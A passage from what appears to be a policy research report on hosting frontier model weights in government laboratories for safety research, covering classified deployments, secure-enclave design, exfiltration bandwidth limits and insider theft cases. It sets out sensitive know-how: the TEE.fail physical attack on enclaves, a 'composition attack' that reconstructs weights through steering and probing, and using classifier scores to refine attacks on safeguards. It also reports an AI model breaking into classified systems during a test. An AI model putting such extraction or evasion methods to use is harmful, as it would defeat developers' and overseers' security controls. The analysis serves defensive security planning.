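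Los Alamos is also preparing a new supercomputer, called Mission, for classified work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) expects deliveries to begin in 2027 and regular classified use in 2028, later than the summer 2026 debut that Vox had reported. It expects a first part of the system, called Starlight, to arrive before the end of 2026. In an August 2026 factsheet, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) also lists evaluating the reliability, safety and security of AI among its aims. That aim would suit a research facility for frontier weights, though the laboratory could pursue it with open-weight models or through an interface.

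### Other classified networks

Microsoft offered a frontier model to US intelligence agencies a year before the delivery to Los Alamos. In May 2024 the company told Bloomberg that, after 18 months of work, it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection. The model could read the files that users gave it but did not learn from them, so secrets in those files would not end up in its weights. Microsoft runs this cloud and already had a close commercial partnership with OpenAI, so the weights stayed with a company that OpenAI trusted even though the users worked for intelligence agencies.

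Anthropic has also relied on cloud companies. In November 2024 it announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use its Claude models through the software company Palantir, on Amazon's cloud. In June 2025 it introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and said that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them. These models refuse less often when a user gives them classified material. Agencies received models that the public could not get, but Anthropic trained them and did not say that agencies could examine them.

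One of Anthropic's projects came closer to safety research. The company put a version of Claude in a Top Secret environment so the NNSA could test whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. The work needed classified expertise and a classified computer, but the testers could do it by asking the model questions and reading its answers.

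Google's product looks more like the arrangement at Los Alamos. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which can run in the customer's building without an outside connection. The customer, Google or a partner company can operate the equipment. Google's weights may therefore sit on machines that another organisation owns and runs, and Google relies on confidential computing to keep the operator from reading them. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract for the isolated version of this cloud in September 2025, though the contract alone does not show that the ministry hosts Gemini.

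OpenAI kept more control in its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon than it has described having at Los Alamos. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that the company will supply models for classified work only through the cloud, with safeguards that it manages and updates. OpenAI engineers with clearances will support the users, and its safety researchers will take part in oversight. The company says it is not providing models without safety training. It also refuses to install models on equipment in the field, partly because they could be used there in autonomous weapons.

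The Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", according to records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI could reduce refusals by retraining the model itself, without giving anyone in the Pentagon access to the weights. The request therefore differs from a researcher's request to examine a model's internals.

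The nuclear weapons agency may also use the cloud more. In 2026 the NNSA, working with Amazon, authorised its first cloud for secret restricted data, a category that covers nuclear weapons information. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes the agency's head, Brandon Williams, as saying that the government could no longer spend five to seven years buying a system. A cloud would let the laboratories get new models sooner, but they would have less control over the machines than they have over Venado.

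The table compares the arrangements as their operators or suppliers have described them.

| Deployment | Who operates the machines | What users are known to get |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | Los Alamos, through its contractor | Prompts and answers |
| GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies | Microsoft | Prompts and answers, with their own files |
| Claude for defence and intelligence agencies | Cloud companies | Prompts and answers, with fewer refusals in Claude Gov |
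| Gemini on the isolated Google Distributed Cloud | The customer, Google or a partner | Prompts and answers, with their own files |
| OpenAI models for the Pentagon | Cloud operator not named; OpenAI manages the safeguards | Prompts and answers, with help from OpenAI engineers |

A government can also lose access to a model it relies on. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth outlined a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across government. A federal judge later called the Pentagon's move "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still open in May. A laboratory halfway through a year of experiments on Claude could have lost access to the model over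 a dispute unrelated to its research or security.

### Models that government researchers can open

Government scientists already have full access to the weights of some other models. In May 2026 Argonne, another Energy Department laboratory, launched a service that runs Google's Gemma models, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (Jamison, 2026, *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*). All are open-weight models, so Argonne can examine or retrain them without a special agreement, and a thief would gain nothing by stealing its copies.

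The three weapons laboratories have also trained a prototype language model together. To keep their data separate, each laboratory trained a copy of the model on its own data and sent only the updated weights to the others, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. Software then averaged the three sets of weights into one model, which each laboratory used for the next round of training. A signed memorandum between the laboratories set the rules for handling data and transferring weights.

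This project shows that the laboratories have staff who can train a language model and rules for moving its weights between sites. In trials, the training software also ran well on Nvidia and AMD chips, including those in El Capitan, so a developer's model might need less adaptation for that machine than expected. But the laboratories owned the prototype and could decide who had access to it. A developer's weights would be much more valuable to a thief, and the laboratories would need the developer's permission for each new use.

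CAISI has also run models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For its 2025 evaluation of them, it downloaded the published weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. This showed that CAISI could operate large models, but it didn't test whether CAISI could keep weights secret, since anyone could download the same files.

### What CAISI and UK AISI receive

In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024, which it had since renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware describes the five agreements as covering every major US frontier developer, though Meta is not included. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements are voluntary, and no law guarantees CAISI's existence.

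The agreements let CAISI test models before release and assess them afterwards. They also cover research, according to MeriTalk. Tests can take place in classified environments, where officials can use secret questions about weapons or hacking. Developers also provide versions with reduced safeguards. A version that rarely refuses lets testers measure a model's knowledge of a subject such as nerve agents, which they can't do if the model refuses every question about it.

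CAISI can do all of this without holding the weights. A developer can remove the filters from its service, or train a version that refuses less, and let the testers use it remotely. For a classified test, the developer could put the model in a cloud approved for secret work, as Anthropic did for the NNSA. The phrase "access to models" in the public accounts could mean any of these arrangements or a copy of the weights, but the accounts do not mention a copy or describe how CAISI would protect one.

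In September 2025, Anthropic said it had let CAISI and UK AISI test early versions of its safeguards and had given them models both with and without safeguards. It said it had also shared internal documents and scores from its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The testers could use these scores to see how close an attack had come to getting through and adjust the next attempt. This is grey-box access to the safeguards, because the scores come from the screening system and don't reveal the main model's activations.

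OpenAI described similar help in the same month. It gave UK AISI unpublished details of its safeguards and versions of models that did not refuse harmful requests. The institute could also read the written reasoning of the monitor that OpenAI used to check conversations, though this reasoning is text rather than a record of the monitor's internal activity.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with UK AISI for joint safety research. One planned topic was how to monitor an AI system's reasoning. The announcement left open whether UK AISI's staff would see activations or only text, and whether they would work on Google's computers. Even so, the agreement is better evidence of a developer's willingness to support government research than a contract to supply a chatbot.

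Time often limits researchers more than the kind of access they have. UK AISI had a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was enough to run prepared tests but not to develop a new probe. Access also depends on US government decisions. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled the model concerned, according to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026). British researchers could similarly lose access to an American model even if its developer wanted them to keep it.

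### From hosting to research

The delivery to Los Alamos shows that a developer will place the weights of a closed model on a classified government machine if it wants the partnership enough. The developer might still refuse to let researchers examine them. A chatbot needs only a text interface, so OpenAI could seal everything else. Researchers would need an interface with more functions, and each added function would give a dishonest user another possible way to extract the weights.

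OpenAI also took a limited risk with o3. The model was already on sale when the briefcases arrived, and better models followed within months. A stolen copy would still have embarrassed the company and helped its rivals, but its value would have fallen quickly. A government laboratory that wanted to study a model before release would be asking for far more sensitive weights. OpenAI insisted on cloud deployment in its Pentagon agreement, which suggests that it prefers to keep control of its models where it can.

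These deployments also don't establish that any site meets SL4 or SL5. Venado seems to fall short of two of RAND's requirements. From SL3 upwards, RAND requires the weights to be kept on dedicated machines. Venado also runs weapons simulations, so o3 would meet this requirement only if part of the system were reserved for it. For SL5, RAND requires people to work in person on a completely isolated network or use a sealed device. Scientists at Livermore and Sandia use Venado remotely, over a network that has no internet connection but spans several sites.

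Other classified systems may have more serious weaknesses. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press in 2026 that Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, had found flaws in sensitive government computers during a test. According to Blaze News, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency. Warner's claim is second-hand, and the official did not say that anyone had exploited the flaws. Neither account includes where the model ran or how much access the testers gave it at the start, which would matter a lot on an isolated network. Still, the exercise resembles the attacks Nevo wanted the government to carry out on AI systems every quarter. A developer considering a government site could reasonably ask for that site's test results.

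## Can a developer keep control of its weights inside a government building?

A developer can protect weights held on government premises from most software attacks if it controls the encryption keys and approves the code, but it cannot yet rely on the chips alone to stop a host that tampers with the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers used a cheap device to defeat the protection in current Intel and AMD processors, which Nvidia's AI chips depend on. A developer would therefore also need its own locks and staff around the hardware. Recordings of a large model's internal activity can be many times bigger than the weights, so government researchers would have to analyse them inside the enclave, using code the developer had approved.

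### From delivery to destruction

One detailed public design is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which an AI security company wrote with the developer. It describes how to run a model on somebody else's machines, including in a customer's own building. It leaves out fine-tuning and interpretability research, but a research enclave could follow much the same steps:

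1. The developer encrypts the weights at its own site, and couriers deliver the encrypted file.
2. The machine loads the enclave program. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The developer's key system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If they match, it releases the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can open.
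5. The enclave decrypts the weights, and researchers run approved code on them.
6. Results leave through one connection with a fixed speed limit.
7. The enclave erases its keys, which makes the encrypted file useless, and staff wipe or shred the drives.

The enclave program is not secret, and it does not need to change often because it loads whichever model the developer supplies. Both sides should read its source code so that the developer can check that it does not leak the weights and the researchers can check that it does not reveal their questions. They also need to know that the running program matches the code they read, since whoever compiles it could add something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which each side compiles the program separately and checks that the results are identical.

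Retired programs are another risk. If the developer replaces an enclave program because of a flaw, the old version still produces a valid attestation. An attacker could start the old version, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. The developer has to remove each retired version from the list of approved programs, and at an air-gapped site somebody has to do this in person.

Erasure, the last step, is the hardest to prove. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that on Nvidia's chips, the keys that protect data in use disappear when the protected session ends or the chip resets. An enclave could attest that it had erased its own keys, but it could not show that nobody had copied them earlier. A thief who had copied the encrypted weights could also keep them for years, in case somebody stole the key or broke the encryption. Fine-tuned versions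 and saved recordings would need the same encryption as the original weights, or they would still be readable after the keys were erased.

### Releasing a key without a network

Cloud enclaves usually get decryption keys online. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that is needed to decrypt it. It puts the public key in its attestation. The developer's key system checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' decryption key with the public key and sends it back.

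The exchange does not need a network. Both messages are small, so a courier could take the attestation to the developer on a drive and return with the locked key. The developer would first supply a random number for the enclave to include in the attestation, to stop anyone from reusing an old one. However, the private key exists only in the enclave's memory and disappears at every restart, so a power cut could stop the research until a courier had made another round trip.

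The developer could avoid the journey by installing its key system in the building, as a locked device whose only connection is a cable to the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for particularly risky models, the key system should stay offline except when the enclave has to decrypt the weights. If the developer's staff were the only people able to switch it on, the company could end the project by refusing to do so again. The device would have to check attestations correctly, which the two companies call a challenging engineering task. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a remote service that compares the chip's evidence with a list of known good values. An air-gapped site could not reach that service, so it would need its own copy of the list, and someone would have to bring in updates.

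In a stricter arrangement, the enclave generates the weights' encryption key and never releases it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. It stops a corrupt employee of the developer from stealing the key, but the developer doesn't hold the key either, so it controls the weights only through the program it approved. Some current enclaves have no permanent storage for secrets. They would have to run continuously and keep the key in memory, so a long power cut would make that copy of the weights unreadable and the developer would have to deliver another.

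The developer and the laboratory could also share control. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to authorise operations on the weights, and suggests splitting a secret between them as one way to enforce this. In a government building, the developer could hold one part and the laboratory's security officer the other, so neither could start the model alone. Keys that expire would give the developer more control, but only if the enclave had a clock that the host could not turn back.

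### What confidential computing protects

The developer has to rely on confidential computing to hide the decrypted weights from the host, because methods that calculate directly on encrypted numbers are not yet practical for large models. In Nvidia's version, the server's main Intel or AMD processor runs a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the host's operating system cannot read. The AI chip has its own protected memory, and data is encrypted as it travels between the two. The system also disables debugging tools and performance counters that might reveal what the chip is doing. An administrator can still switch the server off, but should not be able to read the weights from it.

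This protection slows a model only slightly when it answers prompts. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, tested ordinary use of an open-weight model with 397 billion weights and found that protection reduced output by 1% to 7.5%. Research that copied activations off the AI chip would probably slow down more, because protection slows transfers between the chip and the main processor.

The number of chips that can be protected together is a bigger constraint. The example model's eight H200 chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which can protect eight chips together but, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts that traffic, again for up to eight chips. Full fine-tuning takes at least 114 H200s, far more than one protected group can include. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the later Vera Rubin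 NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack. The rack's 72 chips have about 20.7 terabytes of fast memory in total, enough for the 16 terabytes that full fine-tuning requires, with some left for activations.

The protection also has a structural weakness because it depends on the rest of the server. The draft SL5 standard calls for AI chips that protect their own memory even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell does not meet this requirement, because its memory isolation and its checks on code depend on the protected environment in the main processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the older H100, likewise explains that Nvidia's protection cannot work by itself. Anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also undermines the AI chip's protection.

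Neither the developer nor the government can easily check the design. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University found that Nvidia had published only general descriptions and kept most of the relevant software closed-source. They had to work out what some components did from patents and from the messages sent between components. A developer that uses this system has to trust Nvidia, either Intel or AMD, and everyone who could have tampered with their products.

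### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Thiergart and colleagues write that commercial threat models, which list the attacks a product should stop, exclude physical attacks. But in Nvidia's own document, Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks and promise protection against basic ones. One of their stated goals is to prevent a device attached to the memory connections from leaking data or code.

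Two months after they published this, a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech announced an attack of that kind, called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker places a device between the main processor and its memory, records the traffic and uses it to extract secret keys. These can include the keys that sign attestations. The attack does not break into the AI chip directly, but The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that stolen attestation keys also compromise Nvidia's system. An attacker could then run the workload on an unprotected machine that appeared to be protected. In a government enclave, the developer's key system might release the key for the weights to such a machine.

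Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple, and says it takes three minutes. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of the core of its operating system. Someone attacking over the internet would struggle to get both. A government host would start with both, because it owns the machine and its administrators run the operating system. A single corrupt technician might need only a few minutes alone with the server.

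A software update is unlikely to solve this. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. RAND wants enclaves at SL4 and SL5 to resist physical attack, so these products do not meet its requirement on their own.

The developer would have to compensate with physical control. It could put the servers in a locked cage, keep a key, seal the server cases, film them, and require one person from each organisation to be present whenever the cage is opened. The draft standard leaves open whether the machines with the weights need their own rack, room or building. TEE.fail suggests that a developer would want at least its own locked room. Confidential computing would still add a separate defence there against remote intruders and administrators who never touch the hardware.

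### A sealed device that runs the model

AI chips with better physical protection would reduce the need for cages and guards. The draft standard calls for chips that detect tampering and possibly erase their secrets in response, but manufacturers need years to design such features. RAND's more radical proposal is to hold and run a model at SL5 inside a sealed device, the secure weight module.

Gekker and colleagues have worked out the design in more detail than RAND did. Ordinary servers depend on dozens of components, any of which might expose the weights. The module would contain only circuits for the few operations a model needs to produce an answer, with no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. The developer would write the weights once into a dedicated store. Fixed connections would let the circuits use the weights without copying them into the separate memory for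 inputs and results. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip performed an invalid operation. Because the module would have so few functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it could not release the weights directly.

Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop. They estimate that the complete module is several years away.

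Even if the module were perfect, a thief could train another model to imitate its answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only a few of the most likely tokens, adding random noise to the results, and withholding the model's written reasoning. These precautions would deprive safety researchers of evidence, and the write-once store would rule out ordinary fine-tuning. It might be safe enough to add a circuit that multiplied the activations by a researcher's probe and returned only the score. But each such function would make the module's security harder to prove, and researchers would have to choose the functions years before they saw the model.

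### The draft standard's weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues propose an arrangement that gives researchers more freedom. The machines that read the weights form a weight enclave, a small isolated network inside a larger air-gapped one. Each enclave must stay within one building. A developer may set up several enclaves but may not connect them directly, and staff must move any large amount of data between them on encrypted drives. Only signed code that has passed security tests may run inside an enclave, and a physical limit controls how fast data can leave.

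This limit is the last defence, but the draft gives no figure for it. Each organisation would set the limit according to the size of its model and how long it wanted a theft to take. The method relies on the model being much larger than the output people need from it. If it isn't, Thiergart and colleagues say other controls are necessary.

The assumption is reasonable for text, but not for a complete recording of a model's internal activity. Suppose the example model has 100 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers for every token, and each number takes two bytes. A recording of one token then takes up

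100 × 16,384 × 2 = 3,276,800 bytes,

or about 3.28 megabytes. An experiment with 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each covers ten million tokens, so the full recording is about 33 terabytes, 33 times the size of the weights.

A speed limit can't allow researchers to take out this recording while preventing theft of the weights, because the recording is much larger. At 1 gigabit per second, the recording would take three days to transfer and the weights would take 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, the recording would take more than eight years, but a thief could still remove the weights in 93 days. The table shows what researchers could take out at 1 megabit per second and at about 13 kilobits per second, which is RAND's SL4 limit for this model. It assumes four bytes for each probe score and six for each sparse autoencoder feature.

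| Output from the experiment | Size | Time at 13 kilobits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe score per prompt | 40 kilobytes | 25 seconds | Under a second |
| One probe score per token | 40 megabytes | 7 hours | 5 minutes |
| The 20 strongest features per token, at one layer | 1.2 gigabytes | 9 days | 2.7 hours |
| All activations at one layer | 328 gigabytes | 6.6 years | 30 days |
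| All activations at all layers | 33 terabytes | About 650 years | 8.3 years |
| For comparison: the weights | 1 terabyte | 20 years | 93 days |

Researchers would therefore have to analyse the activations inside the enclave and take out only summaries, which is practical with many methods. A program can compute a probe's score and immediately discard the activations. If researchers wanted to keep the activations, the 33 terabytes would fit on a few large drives. Even at the slowest speed, transferring the scores for all 10,000 prompts out of the enclave would take less than half a minute.

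The draft also recommends moving data-heavy work into the enclave and shortening results before they leave, for example by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. That would suit a company using the model for ordinary work, but safety researchers often need to read the reasoning. They could keep it, since ten million tokens of text is only about 40 megabytes, which would take about seven hours to send at 13 kilobits per second.

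The bandwidth limit is far too low for a live video feed of a researcher's desktop, which can use several megabits per second. Researchers would need either screens inside the enclave or still images, and a 100-kilobyte graph would take about a minute to arrive. The limit also does little to protect keys or a short description of the model's design, which would take a fraction of a second to send.

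### Research with signed code and limited output

Tests of a model's behaviour would fit these rules well because the prompts and replies are text, but getting the prompts into the facility would be difficult. The draft standard treats jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its training) as malicious code. Staff would hold all incoming data in a separate area, screen it for malicious code and quarantine anything suspicious. A safety laboratory deliberately includes many jailbreaks in its test sets, so it would need an exemption or a separate route for them.

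Probes and steering could also work without new code for every experiment. The developer could approve one general program that records activations, applies a probe or adds a steering direction. Researchers would supply the probe or direction as a list of numbers. A direction for one layer of the example model has 16,384 numbers and takes up 33 kilobytes. The same program could run standard fine-tuning and gradient searches, and release only test scores or the inputs that caused a failure.

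A program this flexible might let a dishonest researcher reconstruct the weights. Much of the calculation in each layer has the form y = Wx, where x is a list of incoming numbers, W is a table of weights and y is the result. A researcher who can choose x and read y exactly can set one number in x to 1 and the rest to 0, which makes y equal to one column of W. Neither operation is suspicious alone, since steering involves inserting numbers and probing involves reading them. Thiergart and colleagues use the term "composition attack" for combining individually authorised steps to extract data, and say current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

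The draft describes two possible remedies. The chip could run operations only in an approved order, or engineers could merge several operations into one that releases only the final result. For example, a merged operation could return a probe's score without exposing the activations. The draft leaves open whether either is feasible for interpretability research. Until somebody demonstrates one, the developer would have to depend mainly on the output limit.

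Researchers could compare two versions of a model if both were in the same enclave, because separate enclaves cannot exchange data over a network. The laboratory would need enough computing power to run both at once, or it would have to run them in turn and store the recordings.

The draft's ban on interactive coding would hurt open-ended exploration most. If approval of each change took two working days, researchers who made 20 revisions would spend eight weeks waiting. They could shorten the wait by first developing their code on a smaller open-weight model, since the draft allows unreviewed code on confined machines outside the weight enclave. They would still need more approvals whenever the frontier model behaved differently from the smaller one, and those differences are often what they would be there to study.

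### Who approves the code

If the developer approves the code, it can influence research into its own product. Its reviewers would learn which faults the researchers suspected and how they planned to look for them. The developer could then prepare a response before the study was finished, or train its next model to pass the test. It could also reject code on security grounds that outsiders could not judge. Even honest reviewers might be slow, and a few months' delay could make a finding much less useful.

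It would help to limit the approval process to whether a program could leak the weights. Reviewers do not need to know why the researchers want to run it. If the developer approved a general program once, the researchers could encrypt their prompts and labels so that they were readable only inside the enclave. This would extend the OpenMined trial, in which Anthropic could not see UK AISI's questions. But the developer could not check whether the inputs were part of a composition attack, so it would have to rely on a strict output limit or merged operations instead.

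An outside reviewer could examine the sensitive material for both sides. Gekker and colleagues recommend that security audits of AI companies use assessors with clearances, rotate them regularly and stay separate from advisory work, so that a company cannot block scrutiny by claiming confidentiality. The same safeguards would suit this reviewer. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells such audits. The paper discloses this interest and was independently reviewed.

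Researchers also need to know which model they are studying. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the attestation covers the program that loads the weights, not the weights, so a developer could deliver, perhaps by mistake, a better-behaved version than the one it sells. The enclave could report a fingerprint of the decrypted weights, which would show that the model had stayed the same between experiments. The developer's public service would have to attest to the same fingerprint to show that customers were using that model.

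Independence also depends on who checks the results before they leave. A developer that read every graph and table could object to findings it disliked as well as to leaks. A physical limit on transfer speed restricts the amount of data that can leave, whatever it contains, so the developer would have less reason to read it. The draft standard still calls for monitoring outgoing data, including searching it for hidden messages. The laboratory could assign this monitoring to its own security staff or the outside reviewer, and let the developer see only the volume of traffic and any alarms.

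## How likely is theft or leakage from inside government?

There is too little evidence to calculate the yearly risk of someone stealing a frontier model from a government laboratory. US agencies have lost terabytes of data to their own cleared staff, and sometimes noticed only when the thief published it. AI developers have lost design secrets too, but none had publicly confirmed a theft of weights by the end of 2025. A government site would add risk even if it were safer than the developer, as long as the developer kept its own copy. For example, if the yearly risk of theft were 5% at the developer and 2% at the government site, the combined risk would be 6.9%.

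### Cleared insiders

Edward Snowden was a contractor who maintained computers for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. He began copying files in bulk in July 2012 and left in May 2013 with more than 1.5 million classified documents. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), his methods required no advanced computer skills. He used two download programs that the NSA kept on its networks for administrators and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login details. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so the traffic set off no alarms. When another administrator asked why he was storing so much data, he gave a reason that fitted his duties. His employer reported him to NSA security only on the day the first newspaper article appeared.

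The committee found that the NSA lacked three controls. The agency did not automatically detect misuse of the download programs, disable portable drives on the computers of staff who did not need them, or require a second person to be involved when someone copied data to such a drive. The committee concluded that these controls would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. Without them, any administrator who could read a terabyte file of model weights could also have stolen it. The committee's account is openly hostile to Snowden, and its staff interviewed neither him nor his co-workers, but much of its description of his methods comes from NSA records.

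In August 2016, more than three years after the first article about the leak, the NSA still had not finished four of its planned security improvements. The Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with special privileges and did not consistently secure its server racks. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the leak, gives a more favourable account in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). She describes extensive monitoring of staff for unusual behaviour, and the article adds that high-risk tasks now need approval from two people. The inspector general's findings are ten years old, so a developer would need a current inspection to know which account is accurate now.

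The CIA suffered a loss that more closely resembles the theft of a model. The agency's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that in spring 2016 an employee copied between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes from a network where the CIA developed hacking tools. The task force could not be more precise because nobody had monitored user activity on the network. Users also shared administrator passwords, could reach old data indefinitely and faced no effective controls on portable drives. Yet the CIA had accredited the network, which met all the agency's requirements at the time.

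The CIA did not notice the theft for about a year, until WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had the tools, which it called Vault 7. The task force admitted that the agency might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead. It said the same was true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's specialised systems, which were less well monitored than the main network.

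A court later sentenced the employee, Joshua Schulte, to 40 years in prison for espionage, computer hacking and other crimes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. The trial evidence suggests that the example model's size would not have protected it from theft. Schulte tried to make sure 1 terabyte of data had transferred properly, according to Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools Due to Its Own Lousy Security*. The article dates this to May 2017, presumably an error for 2016, since WikiLeaks announced the leak in March 2017.

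A larger file might have been safer. The final versions of the CIA's tools were in a folder of several terabytes. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, partly because its size made it harder to export. But the folder was also better protected than the rest, so we cannot tell how much its size helped.

Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard airman in Massachusetts, posted secret documents in online chat rooms. He maintained computers for an intelligence unit and had access to a Top Secret network. Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations in wake of Discord leaks* (2023) reports that the Air Force inspector general found staff had confused access to a system with a need to know what was on it. Supervision also failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* reports that some people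 in his unit and chain of command knew about as many as four questionable incidents.

Teixeira typed out documents and photographed printed ones, which would not work for a model. A terabyte is about 64 million pages in Microsoft Word, by the CIA task force's conversion. But the control that failed in his case would also matter in a laboratory, where a technician might be able to copy the weights without having any reason to open them. In January 2026 prosecutors charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor in Maryland with a Top Secret clearance, with unlawfully retaining classified information. Like Snowden and Teixeira, he worked with computers rather than intelligence. A laboratory that carefully limited its researchers but trusted its administrators could still lose the weights through an administrator. A developer-run enclave should reduce this danger, because the government's administrators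 would not have the keys.

### Stolen hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Other attackers used one of them, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, which disrupted hospitals and companies in many countries. The NSA could not recall the tool, just as a developer could not recall stolen weights, but Microsoft could at least repair the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

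The US government has not publicly explained how the hacking tools got out, so outsiders cannot say which control failed or whether a terabyte file of weights on an isolated system would have been safe. One theory is that an NSA operator left the tools on a computer outside the agency. Such a mistake would be less of a danger for a laboratory because, unlike hacking tools, weights don't have to leave the building to be useful.

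In a second, clearer NSA case, also in August 2016, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had been taking secret material home for about two decades. Investigators seized around 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving anything to anyone else. Exit checks had failed for years to stop him from carrying out documents and drives, and one large drive could have held the example model's weights.

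A senior manager can be just as dangerous. Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for Western governments. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of such tools to sell to a Russian broker, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison. He had copied the components from secure networks to a portable drive. Here too, the controls on portable drives failed, and the same failure would have exposed any model weights he could read. The case supports RAND's SL5 rule that nobody may work with the system alone, and that rule would have to cover the head of the laboratory.

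After the CIA's own loss, its task force recommended protecting hacking tools specially by dividing the tools, the knowledge and the people among separate systems and enforcing strict need-to-know access. A laboratory could likewise keep each model, and each set of altered weights, separate from the others.

### Intrusions from outside

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which kept records on US government employees, disclosed the theft of data on about 21.5 million people from its background investigation files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the breach to credentials stolen from a subcontractor. The attack relied on the office's systems being connected to outside networks, so it would not have reached a file on an isolated computer.

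The records stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach disclosed in 2015, could help a thief get access to model weights. They included applicants' answers on the SF-86 security clearance form about their relatives, debts and past problems. US officials suspected China of the theft. A foreign intelligence service could use these records to choose which laboratory employees to approach, particularly those who already held clearances in 2015.

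In July 2025 hackers used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, to break into organisations around the world, including the NNSA, the parent agency of Los Alamos. Microsoft attributed part of the campaign to Chinese groups. The Energy Department said the campaign had affected a very small number of systems, and there was no public evidence that the hackers had obtained classified information.

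OpenAI's o3 was already at Los Alamos by then, possibly on a network that was not yet classified, but there is no public evidence that the hackers reached it. This attack would not have reached an isolated computer either. The hackers might still have found emails on the connected systems about deliveries, maintenance or staff, which would help them plan a theft in person.

Anthropic's Mythos reportedly succeeded against classified systems in 2026. If true, this would be more worrying than success against ordinary systems, because classified systems are supposed to be isolated. But the public accounts are too vague to show which controls failed or whether an outsider could have removed a terabyte of data.

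### The developers' record

Developers have had dishonest insiders too. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers for about a year, starting in May 2022. According to prosecutors, he copied text into notes on his work laptop and uploaded the notes to a personal account. Google monitored data leaving its laptops, but this did not stop him. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. His method would have been impractical for a terabyte of weights and would not have worked on an isolated system.

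A hacker broke into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI in early 2023, *The New York Times* reported in July 2024. The intruder read conversations about the company's technology but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public. The forum was online, so this break-in would not have exposed weights on an isolated system.
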